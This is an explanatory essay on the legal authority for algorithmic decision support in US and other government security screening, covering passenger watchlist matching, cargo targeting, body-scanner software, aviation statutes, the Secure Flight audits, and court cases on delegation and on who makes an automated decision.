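# Legal authority for automated decision support in government security screening

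## Where do algorithms enter security screening, and what does the law ask about them?

Governments screen air travellers, baggage and cargo to keep weapons and explosives off aircraft and to enforce customs and immigration law. Software does a large part of this work, comparing passengers' names with lists of suspected terrorists, ranking shipments by risk, marking suspicious shapes in X-ray images and checking faces against passport photographs. Usually an official then uses the resulting match, score, alarm or recommendation to reach a decision, an arrangement called automated decision support. A fully automated decision takes legal or practical effect on someone before any person has reviewed it. Several legal systems restrict fully automated decisions but place few restrictions on decision support, which gives agencies a reason to describe their systems as decision support.

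Officials sorted airline passengers by risk before they used software to do it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening*, a 2014 briefing for the US Congress, aviation officials used rudimentary profiles in the early 1970s to choose whom to screen, and largely dropped them later in the decade as metal detectors and X-ray machines became mandatory. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government began sorting passengers by risk again, using far more data. Two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) now do most of this work: the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers and bags before flights, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which inspects people and goods crossing the border.

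### Passenger prescreening

Prescreening assesses passengers from their data before they reach the airport checkpoint. Its simplest form is watchlist matching, which compares a traveller's name and date of birth with a government list of named people and flags possible matches. In the United States, TSA's Secure Flight programme makes this comparison. Passengers on the No Fly List cannot board, and those on the Selectee List receive an additional search.

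People compile these lists. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Screening Database and Preventing Terrorist Travel* (2016), staff at intelligence and law enforcement agencies nominate a name, analysts vet it, and the Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI administers, verifies that it meets a standard of reasonable suspicion. Of about 1.56 million nominations in fiscal years 2009 to 2013, the government rejected roughly 1%. Officials therefore make the judgement about a listed person earlier and out of the traveller's sight, and the matching software only checks whether the person with the ticket is the person on the list. The software can be wrong, for example by matching a namesake, because a record in the underlying database needs only a surname and one further identifier, such as a first name.

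Risk rules pick out people who are not on any list. CBP applies them in its Automated Targeting System, which uses passenger name records (PNR, the booking data that airlines hold), visa data, border-crossing history and police records. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017), the rules draw on officers' experience, trends in suspicious activity, past cases and raw intelligence. When a traveller's data match a rule, a CBP officer reviews the match to confirm that the agency is still interested, and officers at the port of entry may then inspect the traveller more closely.

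CBP's system does not score travellers. TSA made a similar choice. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials considered scoring individuals too complex and too controversial to put at the centre of passenger screening, so they sorted people into broad threat categories instead. A category that determines who gets searched is still, in effect, a coarse score.

### Cargo targeting

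Cargo targeting ranks shipments so that officers can open the few that most warrant inspection. CBP's system scores each shipment by applying sets of weighted rules to the carrier's manifest, the importer's advance security filing and the customs entry. An earlier edition of DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment* gives the example of a rule that looks for a commodity rarely imported from the country listed on the form. The system also checks the people named in the documents against lookout records and past violations, and the results count towards the score.

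Officers normally work from the ranking, but DHS acknowledged in 2017 that in some places the system itself puts a shipment on hold once the score passes a threshold. If no officer looks first, that hold is a fully automated decision with a practical effect on the importer, even though DHS calls the system as a whole a decision support tool. An officer can lift the hold later, but the law still has to account for the time before that happens. Canada, which assesses air cargo before loading, has also had to consider where the automated part of the process ends.

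### Objects in images

Object detection software searches a scanner's image of a bag or body for shapes and densities that resemble a weapon or an explosive. If it marks a spot, a screener examines the image and may open the bag or pat down the passenger. If it raises no alarm, the operator can let the bag continue without anyone looking at the image, which is called automatic clearance.

Detection software finds only what its makers built it to find. Raphael Ron, an Israeli aviation security expert whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, argues that terrorists like detection technology because this limit makes it predictable. Ron points out that the box cutters the hijackers carried on September 11 were not prohibited at the time, so even a machine that worked perfectly would have cleared them.

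### Faces

Face verification compares a live photograph with a reference image, usually the one in a passport or identity card. The software scores their similarity and reports a match if the score passes a set threshold. At a staffed desk, an officer sees the result and decides whether to let the traveller through.

Self-service gates are replacing the document-check desk at some airports. In June 2026 TSA was running eGates at Charlotte, Los Angeles and Washington National, where travellers enrolled in its PreCheck or Touchless ID programmes insert a document and walk through a turnstile. TSA told ABC News that the officers who used to check documents move elsewhere in the checkpoint (*New self-service TSA ID checks at some airports could help save time*, 2026). *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (Liang, 2026) describes the new gates as biometric. If a gate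 opens based on a comparison that no officer sees, the machine alone has cleared the traveller's identity.

Searching a gallery of photographs for the closest likeness is harder, because every extra face adds another chance of a wrong match. In 2017, DHS described a plan to do this for travellers of national security interest. CBP would send a photograph to the FBI, whose software would return at most three ranked candidates with no FBI employee involved. CBP officers would then use other information as well as the software's results to decide whether any candidate was the right person.

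### Rules, fixed models and self-learning systems

The law's treatment of all this software depends partly on where its criteria came from. When rules are written by hand, a person chooses each criterion. An official can read, explain and withdraw the rule, and a court can ask whether its criteria are lawful. CBP's targeting rules, as DHS described them in 2017, are of this type. Officers can also define their own rules to suit local or tactical needs, but a person still writes each change.

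A fixed model has no author in that sense. Engineers build it by machine learning. They give a program many past examples, such as X-ray images labelled "knife" or "no knife", and the program adjusts numbers called weights until its answers fit the labels. The engineers then freeze the model. Nobody can simply read its criteria off the weights, but the agency can test the frozen version, record its error rates and confirm that the version in use is the one it approved. A reviewer can therefore ask how well the model was tested, even though there is no rule-writer whose reasons can be examined.

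A self-learning system keeps changing its criteria or weights while in use, without a person approving each change, so last year's test results no longer describe the system the agency is running. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that authorities assessing PNR data against criteria fixed in advance may not use self-learning systems that can change those criteria without human intervention. The term "machine learning" in a contract or press release does not show whether a system is self-learning, because it also covers models that stay fixed in use.

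### Two errors, and why people usually check only one

Any of these systems can produce a false positive, flagging a person or item that is no threat, or a false negative, letting a real threat through. Operators can trade one error against the other by moving the alarm threshold, but for a given system they cannot reduce both that way.

Threats are so rare that even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms. In an invented example, an airport network screens 1,000,000 passengers, of whom 10 are real threats. The software detects 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

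| Invented example | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Everyone else | about 10,000 | about 989,990 | 999,990 |

The software flags about 10 real threats and 10,000 harmless passengers, so a flagged passenger has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being a threat. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would still leave about 100 harmless people for every real threat. An alarm is therefore a reason to check a passenger again, but the software's 99% accuracy is very little help in deciding whether an officer has good grounds to detain that passenger.

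The same figures help explain why people usually check alarms rather than clearances. Reviewing the flagged group takes about 10,000 checks and should find nearly all the threats. Reviewing the cleared group takes almost 990,000 checks to find, on average, a tenth of one threat. Alarms also lead to coercive measures such as a search, a delay or a refusal to board, and legal tradition has long favoured making a person accountable for these. A wrongly flagged traveller usually notices the search and can complain about it, if not about its cause. Passengers endangered by a wrong clearance will probably never hear of it, so they have to be protected through testing and supervision.

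People disagree about how much protection human review of an alarm provides. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, criticised DHS for classing some AI tools as having no impact on rights because a human reviews their output. It argued that people tend to defer to automated results, and that the output may still be used in an investigation or prosecution. But where threats are rare, a screener who sees 1,000 wrong alarms for every right one may instead learn to dismiss alarms, which also weakens the review.

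### Statutes, regulations and internal policy

A statute is a law that the legislature passes, and within constitutional limits it binds both the public and the government. A regulation is a rule that an agency or minister makes under a power that a statute grants. It also binds the public, as well as the agency until the agency properly amends it. Internal policy, which includes directives, manuals and memoranda, governs what staff do but cannot give the agency a power over the public that no statute grants. Outsiders can seldom enforce it in court, although British and Canadian judges sometimes hold an agency to a policy it led people to rely on.

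A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. § 44909, authorizes U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to collect passenger name records (PNR), and a customs regulation implements it. A privacy assessment that the Department of Homeland Security wrote about itself describes the practice of having an officer review each match.

Much of the American control over screening algorithms is at this lowest level. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. Agencies also publish yearly lists of their AI uses under the same memorandum. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* counts 198 uses at DHS in 2024, excluding classified tools. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that law enforcement was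 the most common purpose at DHS in 2025.

Agencies can fail to follow even detailed policies. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that DHS's chief privacy officer had not carried out the compliance review of TSA's face recognition that a departmental directive required. It was unclear whether the directive still applied, according to EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025). CBP discovered that its targeting system was keeping copied records for 15 years, although it had said in published assessments that it would follow the source database's retention period if that was shorter. It promised an internal evaluation within a year.

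### The legal ideas

Unlike a private person, who may do anything the law does not forbid, a government agency needs legal authority to act, meaning a power given by statute or by regulation made under one. As authority for its targeting system, DHS mainly cites customs and immigration provisions on searching people, vehicles and goods, some of them far older than computers, along with newer statutes on trade and port security. People disagree about whether a general power to search includes the power to use an algorithm to choose whom to search. Supporters of the broader reading argue that officers have always had to choose somehow, and that legislatures commonly set the task and leave the method to the agency. Opponents argue that an officer's choice affects the people the officer meets, while the software first examines the data of everyone who travels.

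Delegation means passing a legal power from the official named in the statute to someone else. Courts generally accept that the head of an agency can act through staff, but software is not staff, and the older cases offer little guidance on it.

Discretion is the choice a statute leaves to an official. An officer has discretion if the statute says they "may" search a bag, but almost none if it says they "shall" refuse boarding to a listed person. Someone with discretion has to exercise it, so if a screener treats every alarm as an order, one can object that nobody made the choice the legislature required.

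Procedural fairness is the duty to give an affected person notice, reasons and a chance to respond, in proportion to what is at stake. A lasting ban on flying requires much more of this than a second pass through a scanner, which requires almost none. But secrecy about intelligence sources makes these protections hard to provide to people who are banned.

In judicial review, a court examines whether an agency acted lawfully. The judge asks whether the agency had the power to make the decision, followed a fair procedure and can justify the result on the record, but does not usually ask whether the decision was the best one. If the agency falls short, the court can set the decision aside and send it back. When the agency used an algorithm, the outcome depends heavily on whether the record shows which rule or model version ran, what it produced and what the officer did next.

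Any screening tool raises five legal questions. The first is whether the agency may use it at all, and whether a general power is enough or a statute must mention the software. The second is who made the decision: the officer, the agency head, the supplier or, under some statutes, an official whom the law treats as the author of the computer's output. The third is what a person must do between the output and its effect, and whether a glance at the screen counts. The fourth is who monitors the system after approval, when the threats, the data or the model change. The fifth is how someone can contest the result. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), from GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes the options for US citizens and other US persons with watchlist problems: the department's redress programme, requests under the Freedom of Information Act and lawsuits.

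## What do United States aviation security statutes say about machines and people?

Congress has named several screening tools in aviation law, ordered TSA to use some of them, and for some years withheld money from one until auditors had examined it. Most of these rules are in sections 44901 and 44903 of title 49 of the United States Code. Congress added to the two sections over decades, and their provisions divide the work between people and machines in different ways.

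### The federal employee rule

Section 44901(a) of the U.S. Code requires TSA to provide for the screening of every passenger and all property carried on a passenger aircraft. On flights that start in the United States, a federal employee must do the screening before boarding, except where section 44920 lets an approved private company supply the screeners. The provision uses the civil service statute's definition of "employee", which covers people appointed to federal posts, so a computer program cannot be one. Subsection (b) requires uniformed TSA personnel to supervise the screening and lets them order the dismissal of anyone who performs it.

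Congress exempted "identifying passengers and baggage for screening under the CAPPS", the Computer-Assisted Passenger Prescreening System, from the employee rule. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009), airlines using CAPPS compared each passenger's reservation and itinerary with weighted characteristics that TSA had linked to terrorists, and passengers who matched them received extra screening. Without this exemption, the employee rule would have put federal staff in charge of a job that airline computers were already doing.

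The exception also supports an argument that a federal employee must carry out the selection whenever the tool is something other than CAPPS. If choosing whom to search were not part of screening, Congress would not have needed to exempt it. The exception also covers positive bag-match, in which an airline checks that no suitcase flies without its owner. Subsection (e) lists bag-matching as a way to screen baggage, which strengthens the argument. But legislatures often add exceptions out of caution, and courts do not always assume that each one was necessary.

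Even if selection is screening, the words "carried out by" do not specify how much the employee must do. Subsection (d) requires TSA to install enough explosives detection machines that all checked baggage "is screened by those systems". The two rules are compatible only if an employee can carry out screening by running a machine, and neither requires the employee to look at an image that raised no alarm. For air cargo, Congress provided that reviewing shipping information alone does not count as screening, but it set no similar limit on relying on data about passengers.

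### Software in body scanners

Congress added section 44901(l) in 2012, after body scanners had produced images showing the surface of a passenger's skin. The section required TSA to equip every scanner with automatic target recognition software, defined as software that produces the same generic image for every person screened.

That definition is about privacy. It sets no detection rate, no limit on false alarms and no rule for what the officer must do when the software marks a spot. Effectiveness matters only as a reason for delay. TSA could postpone the requirement for up to a year at a time if scanners with the software were "not substantially as effective" as scanners without it, or if the software needed more testing. TSA then had to report to Congress within 60 days.

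The requirement still has a large effect, because it leaves software rather than officers to read the image. An officer who sees only a generic figure can check an alarm with a pat-down, but has no image in which to spot a weapon the software missed. Congress protected passengers from being seen undressed, but set no standard for how accurately the software must read the image.

In section 44903 of the U.S. Code, *Air transportation security*, Congress told TSA to set performance standards for biometric systems that control airport workers' access to secure areas. TSA must also establish procedures for false matches, false non-matches and failures to enroll a person, each of which Congress defined. Section 44903 contains no similar standards for comparing passengers' faces.

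### Conditions before deployment

Congress took the most care over CAPPS II, an algorithm that never came into use. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, its predecessor, CAPPS, dated from 1996 and was a stopgap until airports could screen all bags for explosives. CAPPS II would have given every airline passenger a colour-coded risk score: green for minimal risk, yellow for extra security, and red for referral to law enforcement and possible arrest.

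Congress first used its control of spending to restrict CAPPS II. Section 519 of the homeland security appropriations act for fiscal 2004, reproduced in ACLU's *Legislation mandating GAO report on CAPPS II* (2004), barred TSA from spending money on the system, except for tests, until GAO had reported on a list of conditions. In December 2003 Congress put eight conditions into an ordinary statute, section 607 of the Vision 100 Act. DHS could not put CAPPS II into operation until it had certified to Congress that all eight had been met. One condition was proof that the system could make "an accurate predictive assessment" of who would be a threat.

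TSA abandoned CAPPS II in 2004 and turned to Secure Flight. That October, *108th Congress Public Law 334*, the appropriations act for fiscal 2005, extended the spending conditions to Secure Flight and any successor, and its section 522 raised the number of conditions to ten. During testing, TSA could not use passengers' data to delay anyone or deny boarding unless the name matched a government watchlist. In December, Congress gave Secure Flight a permanent legal basis in section 44903(j)(2)(C), with seven duties, and released it from section 607.

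| Requirement | Section 607 (2003) | Section 522 (2004) | Section 44903(j)(2)(C) (permanent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal and correction of errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Few false positives | In establishing identity and assigning risk | In establishing identity and assigning risk | In establishing identity only |
| Proof that search tools are accurate and can predict threats | Yes | Yes, with stress tests | No |
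| Internal oversight board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards against abuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection from unauthorized access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policies for effective oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No specific privacy concerns in the system's architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allowance for states that depend on air travel | No | Yes | No, but a separate power allows it |
| Cost estimates and spending plans | No | Yes | No |

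The permanent duties do not require proof of accuracy, and they no longer mention risk levels. Both omissions make sense for a system that compares names with a list. They also mean that if TSA added a predictive score to Secure Flight today, no duty in section 44903 would require it to show that the predictions were accurate. None of the three provisions sets a numerical limit on false positives.

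Congress also changed its wording about who stops a passenger. Under section 522, passengers "delayed or prohibited from boarding" by TSA could appeal "such decision". The permanent provision instead lets passengers appeal if they were stopped because the prescreening system "determined that they might pose a security threat". Read literally, this wording means that the software makes the determination. But the phrase is in a clause about appeals, and a court would probably want clearer language before concluding that Congress had given a computer the power to decide.

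In practice, Secure Flight clears most passengers without human review. According to GAO, staff review only passengers whom the software has marked for extra screening or refusal. The CAPPS exception does not mention Secure Flight, so someone could argue that these clearances break the federal employee rule. TSA would probably answer that Congress, in a later and more specific provision, ordered the government to take over the comparison from the airlines and must have expected a computer to do it. This is a good answer, particularly because a cleared passenger still passes through a staffed checkpoint.

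### The ban on scoring unlisted passengers

Section 522(c) of the 2005 appropriations act unconditionally barred the use of the act's money to "develop or test algorithms assigning risk to passengers" whose names were not on government watchlists, so no certificate or audit could lift the ban.

The ban covered developing and testing systems but did not mention operating an existing one, so airlines could keep running CAPPS, which did not need a watch list. In 2009, GAO found that TSA still required airlines to run it.

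*109th Congress Public Law 90*, the appropriations act for fiscal 2006, renewed the ban in almost the same words. Neither version made it permanent. Elsewhere in the 2006 act, Congress wrote "for fiscal year 2006 and thereafter" or "hereafter" when it wanted a rule to last, but it applied the ban only to funds in "this or previous appropriations Acts". Congress also never added the ban to section 44903, so it restricts TSA's use of later funds only if a later appropriations act repeats it.

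By 2018 DHS was paying for something close to what the ban had described. The Intercept (2018) reported on a contract to add predictive models to the Global Travel Assessment System, open-source software that DHS offers to other countries for checking passengers against watchlists. According to the contract's technical overview, the purpose was to improve "identification of high risk passengers". DHS evidently did not think the ban prevented this, perhaps because it no longer applied to the money or because the software was for foreign governments.

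### How the audit worked

The 2006 act also tightened the procedure for the ten conditions by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to certify, and GAO to report, that the programme met them all. If GAO disagreed, it had to keep reviewing.

The department certified all ten on September 24, 2008. In its first assessment, presented to congressional staff in January 2009, GAO found that TSA had generally not achieved five of them: accuracy and stress testing, safeguards against abuse, protection from hackers, privacy, and cost estimates. TSA had checked that the system could handle its expected peak load, but had not tested it beyond that load to find where it failed, although its own test plans required this. It had also left 10 of the 14 performance requirements out of that round of stress testing.

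GAO found that by April 2009 TSA had generally achieved nine of the ten conditions and conditionally achieved the tenth, on costs and schedule. In April 2010, GAO (2010) reported that TSA had generally achieved all ten. TSA estimated that the programme would cost $1.36 billion through fiscal 2020.

GAO, an outside auditor, therefore found within months that the department had certified unfinished work, and the department then finished it. This is good evidence for independent review before deployment, but weaker evidence that the review established what Congress had asked about. GAO used "generally achieved" to mean that TSA had completed the key activities in line with federal guidance and good practice, which is mostly a test of management. For false positives, GAO relied on TSA's plan to collect dates of birth, a 2004 test showing that this would reduce mistaken matches, and TSA's statement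 that the January 2009 rate met its own target.

According to the audit, Secure Flight gives each passenger a numeric score for how closely their data fit a watchlist record, and TSA decides how much weight to give each item and what score counts as a possible match. A contractor tested the system with simulated passengers and a simulated watchlist, using a wider range of birth dates than TSA's settings allowed. Secure Flight missed some records the contractor counted as matches. TSA's intelligence staff judged the risk acceptable and said a wider range would produce too many false positives. The miss rate is secret, so nobody outside government can assess that judgement.

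GAO did not have to decide whether Secure Flight could predict who was dangerous. According to a footnote, TSA had not designed the system to do this, so that part of the condition did not apply. TSA's design in effect met the hardest requirement. The conditions and the spending ban probably encouraged that design, although GAO does not say so.

CAPPS, which did select people by their characteristics, received much less attention. One of the ten conditions required TSA to adjust the rules for states whose residents depend on flying and might otherwise regularly trigger extra screening. TSA said it had done so, but GAO found TSA had no data on the effect and recommended asking the airlines. TSA replied in 2011 that later changes had made the recommendation obsolete, and GAO closed it as not implemented.

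Secure Flight also began operating before the audit ended. In late January 2009, TSA took over matching on a limited number of flights for one airline, when by GAO's count it had generally achieved six of the ten conditions. GAO considered this enough for initial operations and described the Secretary's certification as the legal trigger for deployment. But the 2006 act also required GAO to report that the programme had "successfully met" all ten, so under the act's wording TSA could have defended that start only as a test.

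### Must the statute name the tool?

A statute mentions Secure Flight by name. The consolidated terrorist watchlist the program uses came mostly from a presidential directive and agreements between agencies, and five Muslim American citizens argued that Congress had never authorized the watchlist. They pointed out that the statute setting out TSA's general duties does not contain the word "watchlist". Four of them said that repeated extra screening showed they were on the Selectee List. The fifth, Adis Kovac, had been on the No Fly List until the government removed him in 2019.

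The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, in *Kovac v. Wray* (2023), began with the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find that an agency has a power of vast economic or political significance unless Congress clearly granted it. The judge held that the watchlist had that significance because it listed more than a million people, had no limit on its size and led to searches and interrogations.

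The judge nevertheless found clear authorization. Section 44904(a) directs TSA and the FBI to assess threats to air travel, including individuals able and willing to commit terrorist acts, and to choose "the most effective method" of monitoring them. In the judge's view, a list of suspects was one such method, and Congress could authorize it without using the agencies' own label for it.

On appeal, a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit reached the same result in *Kovac v. Wray* for different reasons. Judge Leslie Southwick (2024), writing for the panel, held that a court must start with the statute's text and turn to the major questions doctrine only if the text is ambiguous. The panel found no ambiguity, so it did not decide whether the doctrine applied.

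The panel found the authority by reading several acts together. In 2001 Congress told TSA to cross-check federal database records on people who might be a threat, and to use the information to stop them from boarding. In 2002 it required agencies to share information on terrorism and told DHS to harmonize its databases with theirs. The 2004 act that established Secure Flight required the government to compare passengers with the "automatic selectee and no fly lists", using the consolidated "terrorist watchlist". In 2007 Congress strengthened the appeals process for people wrongly identified as threats, and in 2018 it required repeated watchlist checks for members of PreCheck. The panel thought it implausible that Congress would keep expanding the use of a list it believed to be unlawful.

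The plaintiffs replied that Congress could not retroactively approve what an agency had done without authority. Judge Southwick rejected this argument because the authority was in place at least six years before the earliest alleged injury, in 2013, and because Supreme Court decisions let Congress ratify official acts retroactively.

The ruling binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it covers only the screening of airline passengers. The panel had no power to rule on the list's use in traffic stops, gun purchases, licensing and immigration, because the plaintiffs had not shown that any of these uses had harmed them. No one asked the panel to decide whether the matching software worked well enough.

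### From a list to a risk score

A risk score assesses a passenger without reference to any list, so only part of the reasoning in *Kovac* applies to it. In that case, the government described the statutes to the panel as concentric circles. The outermost circle contains general powers to collect and analyse intelligence, and the next contains duties to share it. The third contains duties to screen people against the consolidated list, and the innermost contains duties to check airline passengers against the No Fly and Selectee Lists. The two inner circles contain the most specific authority, but they do not apply to someone who is on no list.

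The government would still have arguments that it may score passengers. TSA's general statute lets it use government information to identify passengers "who may be a threat" and does not require a list. The district court read section 44904(a) to let TSA and the FBI choose their method of monitoring threats, and that reading could cover a score as well as a watchlist. Congress has also known about selection by characteristics for decades, because it wrote CAPPS into section 44901(a) and left it there when it amended that subsection in 2018.

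Two provisions of section 44903 offer further support. Subsection (j)(2)(A) requires Secure Flight to "evaluate" all passengers, a broader word than "compare". Subsection (j)(2)(B) allows adjustments in isolated states where passengers' "routine characteristics" regularly trigger extra screening, which presupposes a system that responds to characteristics. Congress wrote both provisions for CAPPS and substituted Secure Flight's name in 2018. The substitution also supports the opposing view, because CAPPS weighed characteristics, whereas Secure Flight matches lists.

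The legislative history is the best argument against a general power to score passengers. In *Kovac*, the panel inferred approval from Congress's repeated expansion of the watchlist. By contrast, Congress blocked CAPPS II until DHS could prove its accuracy, refused money for new algorithms to score unlisted passengers, and then wrote a permanent statute without the language on risk levels and prediction. The government could fairly answer that Congress would not have needed to cut off money for something already unlawful, but this shows at most that Congress thought the power might exist.

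A court could well find the text ambiguous, and it would then face the question that the Fifth Circuit avoided. If a list of a million people has vast political significance, a system that scores every airline passenger has at least as much. The answer would depend largely on how TSA used the score. TSA already selects some passengers for extra screening at random, so using a score to choose some of them would add little to its power over any one person. TSA would need much clearer authority to use a score to keep an unlisted person off an aircraft, and none of these provisions clearly gives it that authority.

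The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* counts at least 22 reasons why TSA and CBP gave American citizens additional screening in 2023. TSA alone drew on at least ten lists and processes. *Overdue Scrutiny for Watch Listing and Risk Prediction* (Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez, 2023) criticizes DHS programmes that flag people whose activity fits a pattern. It argues that vague standards draw in people with no connection to terrorism, most of them Muslims, people of colour, or people of Middle Eastern and South Asian descent.

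One such programme was Quiet Skies, in which TSA used travel patterns to select passengers for extra screening and observation by air marshals. DHS announced in June 2025 that it was ending the programme. In Senate testimony that September, Harper (2025) called Quiet Skies a waste of taxpayers' money and said officials had misused it for political purposes. Because DHS closed the programme itself, the decision set no precedent on whether TSA had the authority to run it.

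Congress has not settled the matter either. The latest amendment to section 44903 recorded in the U.S. Code, from 2022, only updated a cross-reference on advisory committees. Legislators still use appropriations to control individual programmes. According to *Airport Alert*, a bulletin from the American Association of Airport Executives, the House homeland security bill for fiscal 2027 would prohibit TSA from charging a fee for ConfirmID, a programme for vetting travellers, but that prohibition would not restrict the vetting itself.

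### When new technology needs public comment

An agency that has authority to use a tool may still have to consult the public first. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposal and consider comments before adopting a rule that binds the public. Interpretations of existing law, general statements of policy and rules about the agency's own procedure are exempt.

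In *EPIC v. DHS* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington applied these rules to body scanners. TSA had made the scanners a primary method of screening passengers without inviting comment, and argued that all three exemptions applied. The court held that none did. TSA's decision was more than internal procedure because it substantially changed what passengers had to undergo. It was not an interpretation because it turned a broad command to detect weapons into a specific new obligation for travellers. It was also not a mere statement of policy, since passengers had to comply.

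The court rejected EPIC's claim that the scanners violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, and it let TSA keep using them while it consulted the public. TSA proposed a rule in 2013 and finished it in 2016, after the scanners had been in routine use for years.

The court's reasoning fits visible equipment better than software that passengers cannot see. A new face recognition gate changes what a traveller must do, so TSA would struggle to call it internal procedure. A new matching threshold changes who is searched but not how the search is done. TSA could call that a technical setting, but a traveller who is searched on every trip because of it could reasonably reply that it affects them more than a new scanner would.

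TSA's 2008 Secure Flight regulation sets out what airlines must do, including collecting each passenger's full name and date of birth, but leaves the matching settings to TSA. Details of those settings are Sensitive Security Information, which federal law lets TSA withhold from the public. Publishing exact thresholds could help a listed person avoid a match. But TSA could invite comment on whether to use a score at all, what kinds of data the score may use and what may happen to someone who scores high, without revealing the settings.

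## When a machine contributes, who has made the decision?

Statutes usually give a power to a named official, such as a minister, the head of an agency or an immigration officer. If someone else exercises the power, a court can set the decision aside, even if it was sensible. But no minister reads every file, so courts have had to decide how much of the work staff may do. The same rules now have to cover software that can do nearly all of that work.

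### The official named in the statute

The leading American case is Morgan v. United States (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum charges for agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards, under a statute that required a "full hearing" first. The agents alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on what department staff said about it. The Supreme Court held that, if this was true, the agents had not received the hearing the statute required. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," but he accepted that an examiner could take the evidence and subordinates could sift and analyse it, provided that the person who decided then considered it.

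When the dispute returned to the Court in 1941, the justices made this rule hard to enforce. Lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he studied the record. The Court said that they should not have probed an official's mental processes, any more than they could probe a judge's. Later cases allow such questioning mainly where a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith. An American official must consider the matter, but someone affected by the decision can seldom ask the official whether that happened. Screening software may change this in practice, because its logs can show, without any questioning, how long an officer had a case open.

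American agencies may pass most powers down to their own staff. In U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington said that courts presume Congress allows this but does not allow agencies to hand their powers to outsiders. The FCC had let state commissions decide which parts of their networks telephone companies must share with competitors, and the court struck this down. The court said an agency may take facts and advice from outside but may not rubber-stamp the advice.

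The Secretary of Homeland Security may delegate functions to any "officer, employee, or organizational unit" of the department. A program is none of these, and the company that supplies it is outside the department. If a contractor picks the score above which TSA searches a passenger, and nobody at TSA examines the choice, the passenger's best objection would be that a contractor made it, rather than that TSA used software.

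British law reaches a similar result through different reasoning. In Carltona v Commissioners of Works (1943), the government had requisitioned a company's food factory, and the company objected that a civil servant, not the minister, had made the decision. Lord Greene, in the Court of Appeal, answered that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally. Constitutionally, the official's decision is the minister's own, so strictly there is no delegation. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision.

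The principle does not apply when a statute requires the minister's personal judgement. In R v Adams (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the Northern Ireland Secretary had to consider personally whether to intern someone without trial. A junior minister had signed the 1973 order against Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, so the court quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape.

### Is software a delegate or a tool?

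A delegate receives a legal power and answers for its use. A program can do neither, so most lawyers would class it as a tool, like a calculator or a metal detector. On this view, an agency that uses software has not delegated any power, and the officer who uses the output makes the decision. This is accurate for most decision support. For example, an officer who reads a watchlist match, checks the date of birth and sends the passenger for a search has made the decision to search.

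The argument that an official made the decision is weaker when nobody reads the output, as when CBP's cargo system places a hold once a score passes a threshold. The agency can reply that the official who approved the threshold decided all such cases in advance, much as a traffic engineer who sets a light decides when cars will stop.

The reply is reasonable where the statute attaches a fixed consequence to a fact a computer can establish. It is weak where the statute says that an officer "may" act, because an officer with discretion must stay willing to consider the individual case. Lawyers call it fettering when an official applies a rule too rigidly to allow exceptions. The reply is also weaker for a fixed model than for a written rule, because the official who approved the model cannot say which features of a shipment will trigger a hold.

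Legislatures can settle by statute whether a computer may make a minister's decisions. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows an officer, or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", to make the minister's benefit decisions. The Carltona principle already allowed officers to decide on a minister's behalf. Parliament either doubted that the principle extended to computers or wanted to avoid disputes about whether it did.

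### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

Judges of the Federal Court of Australia argued over this question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The officer handling the request had the legal authority to grant it but believed he did not. He entered some information into a template for bulk letters and sent the resulting letter without reading it.

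According to the letter, the office would accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including interest, if Pintarich paid by 30 January 2015. He showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the office told him that it would waive only a very small part of the interest. He argued that the letter had already used up the office's power to decide, so the later decision was beyond its powers (AUSPUBLAW, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, 2018).

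Two of the three judges, Mark Moshinsky and Roger Derrington, agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt, but they still ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and some outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision for the letter to express. The judges took this test from a refugee case about when a tribunal's decision becomes final, and accepted that it might not suit every issue.

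Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the test described how officials usually decide but was fast becoming out of date, because "technology has altered how decisions are in fact made". He would have asked instead whether the agency acted within its normal practices and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. He compared the letter to one that an officer dictates, a typist gets wrong and the officer signs without reading. Such a letter would bind the agency. Otherwise, he wrote, an agency could disown a decision by pointing to a difference between its officer's thinking and the wording of its letter.

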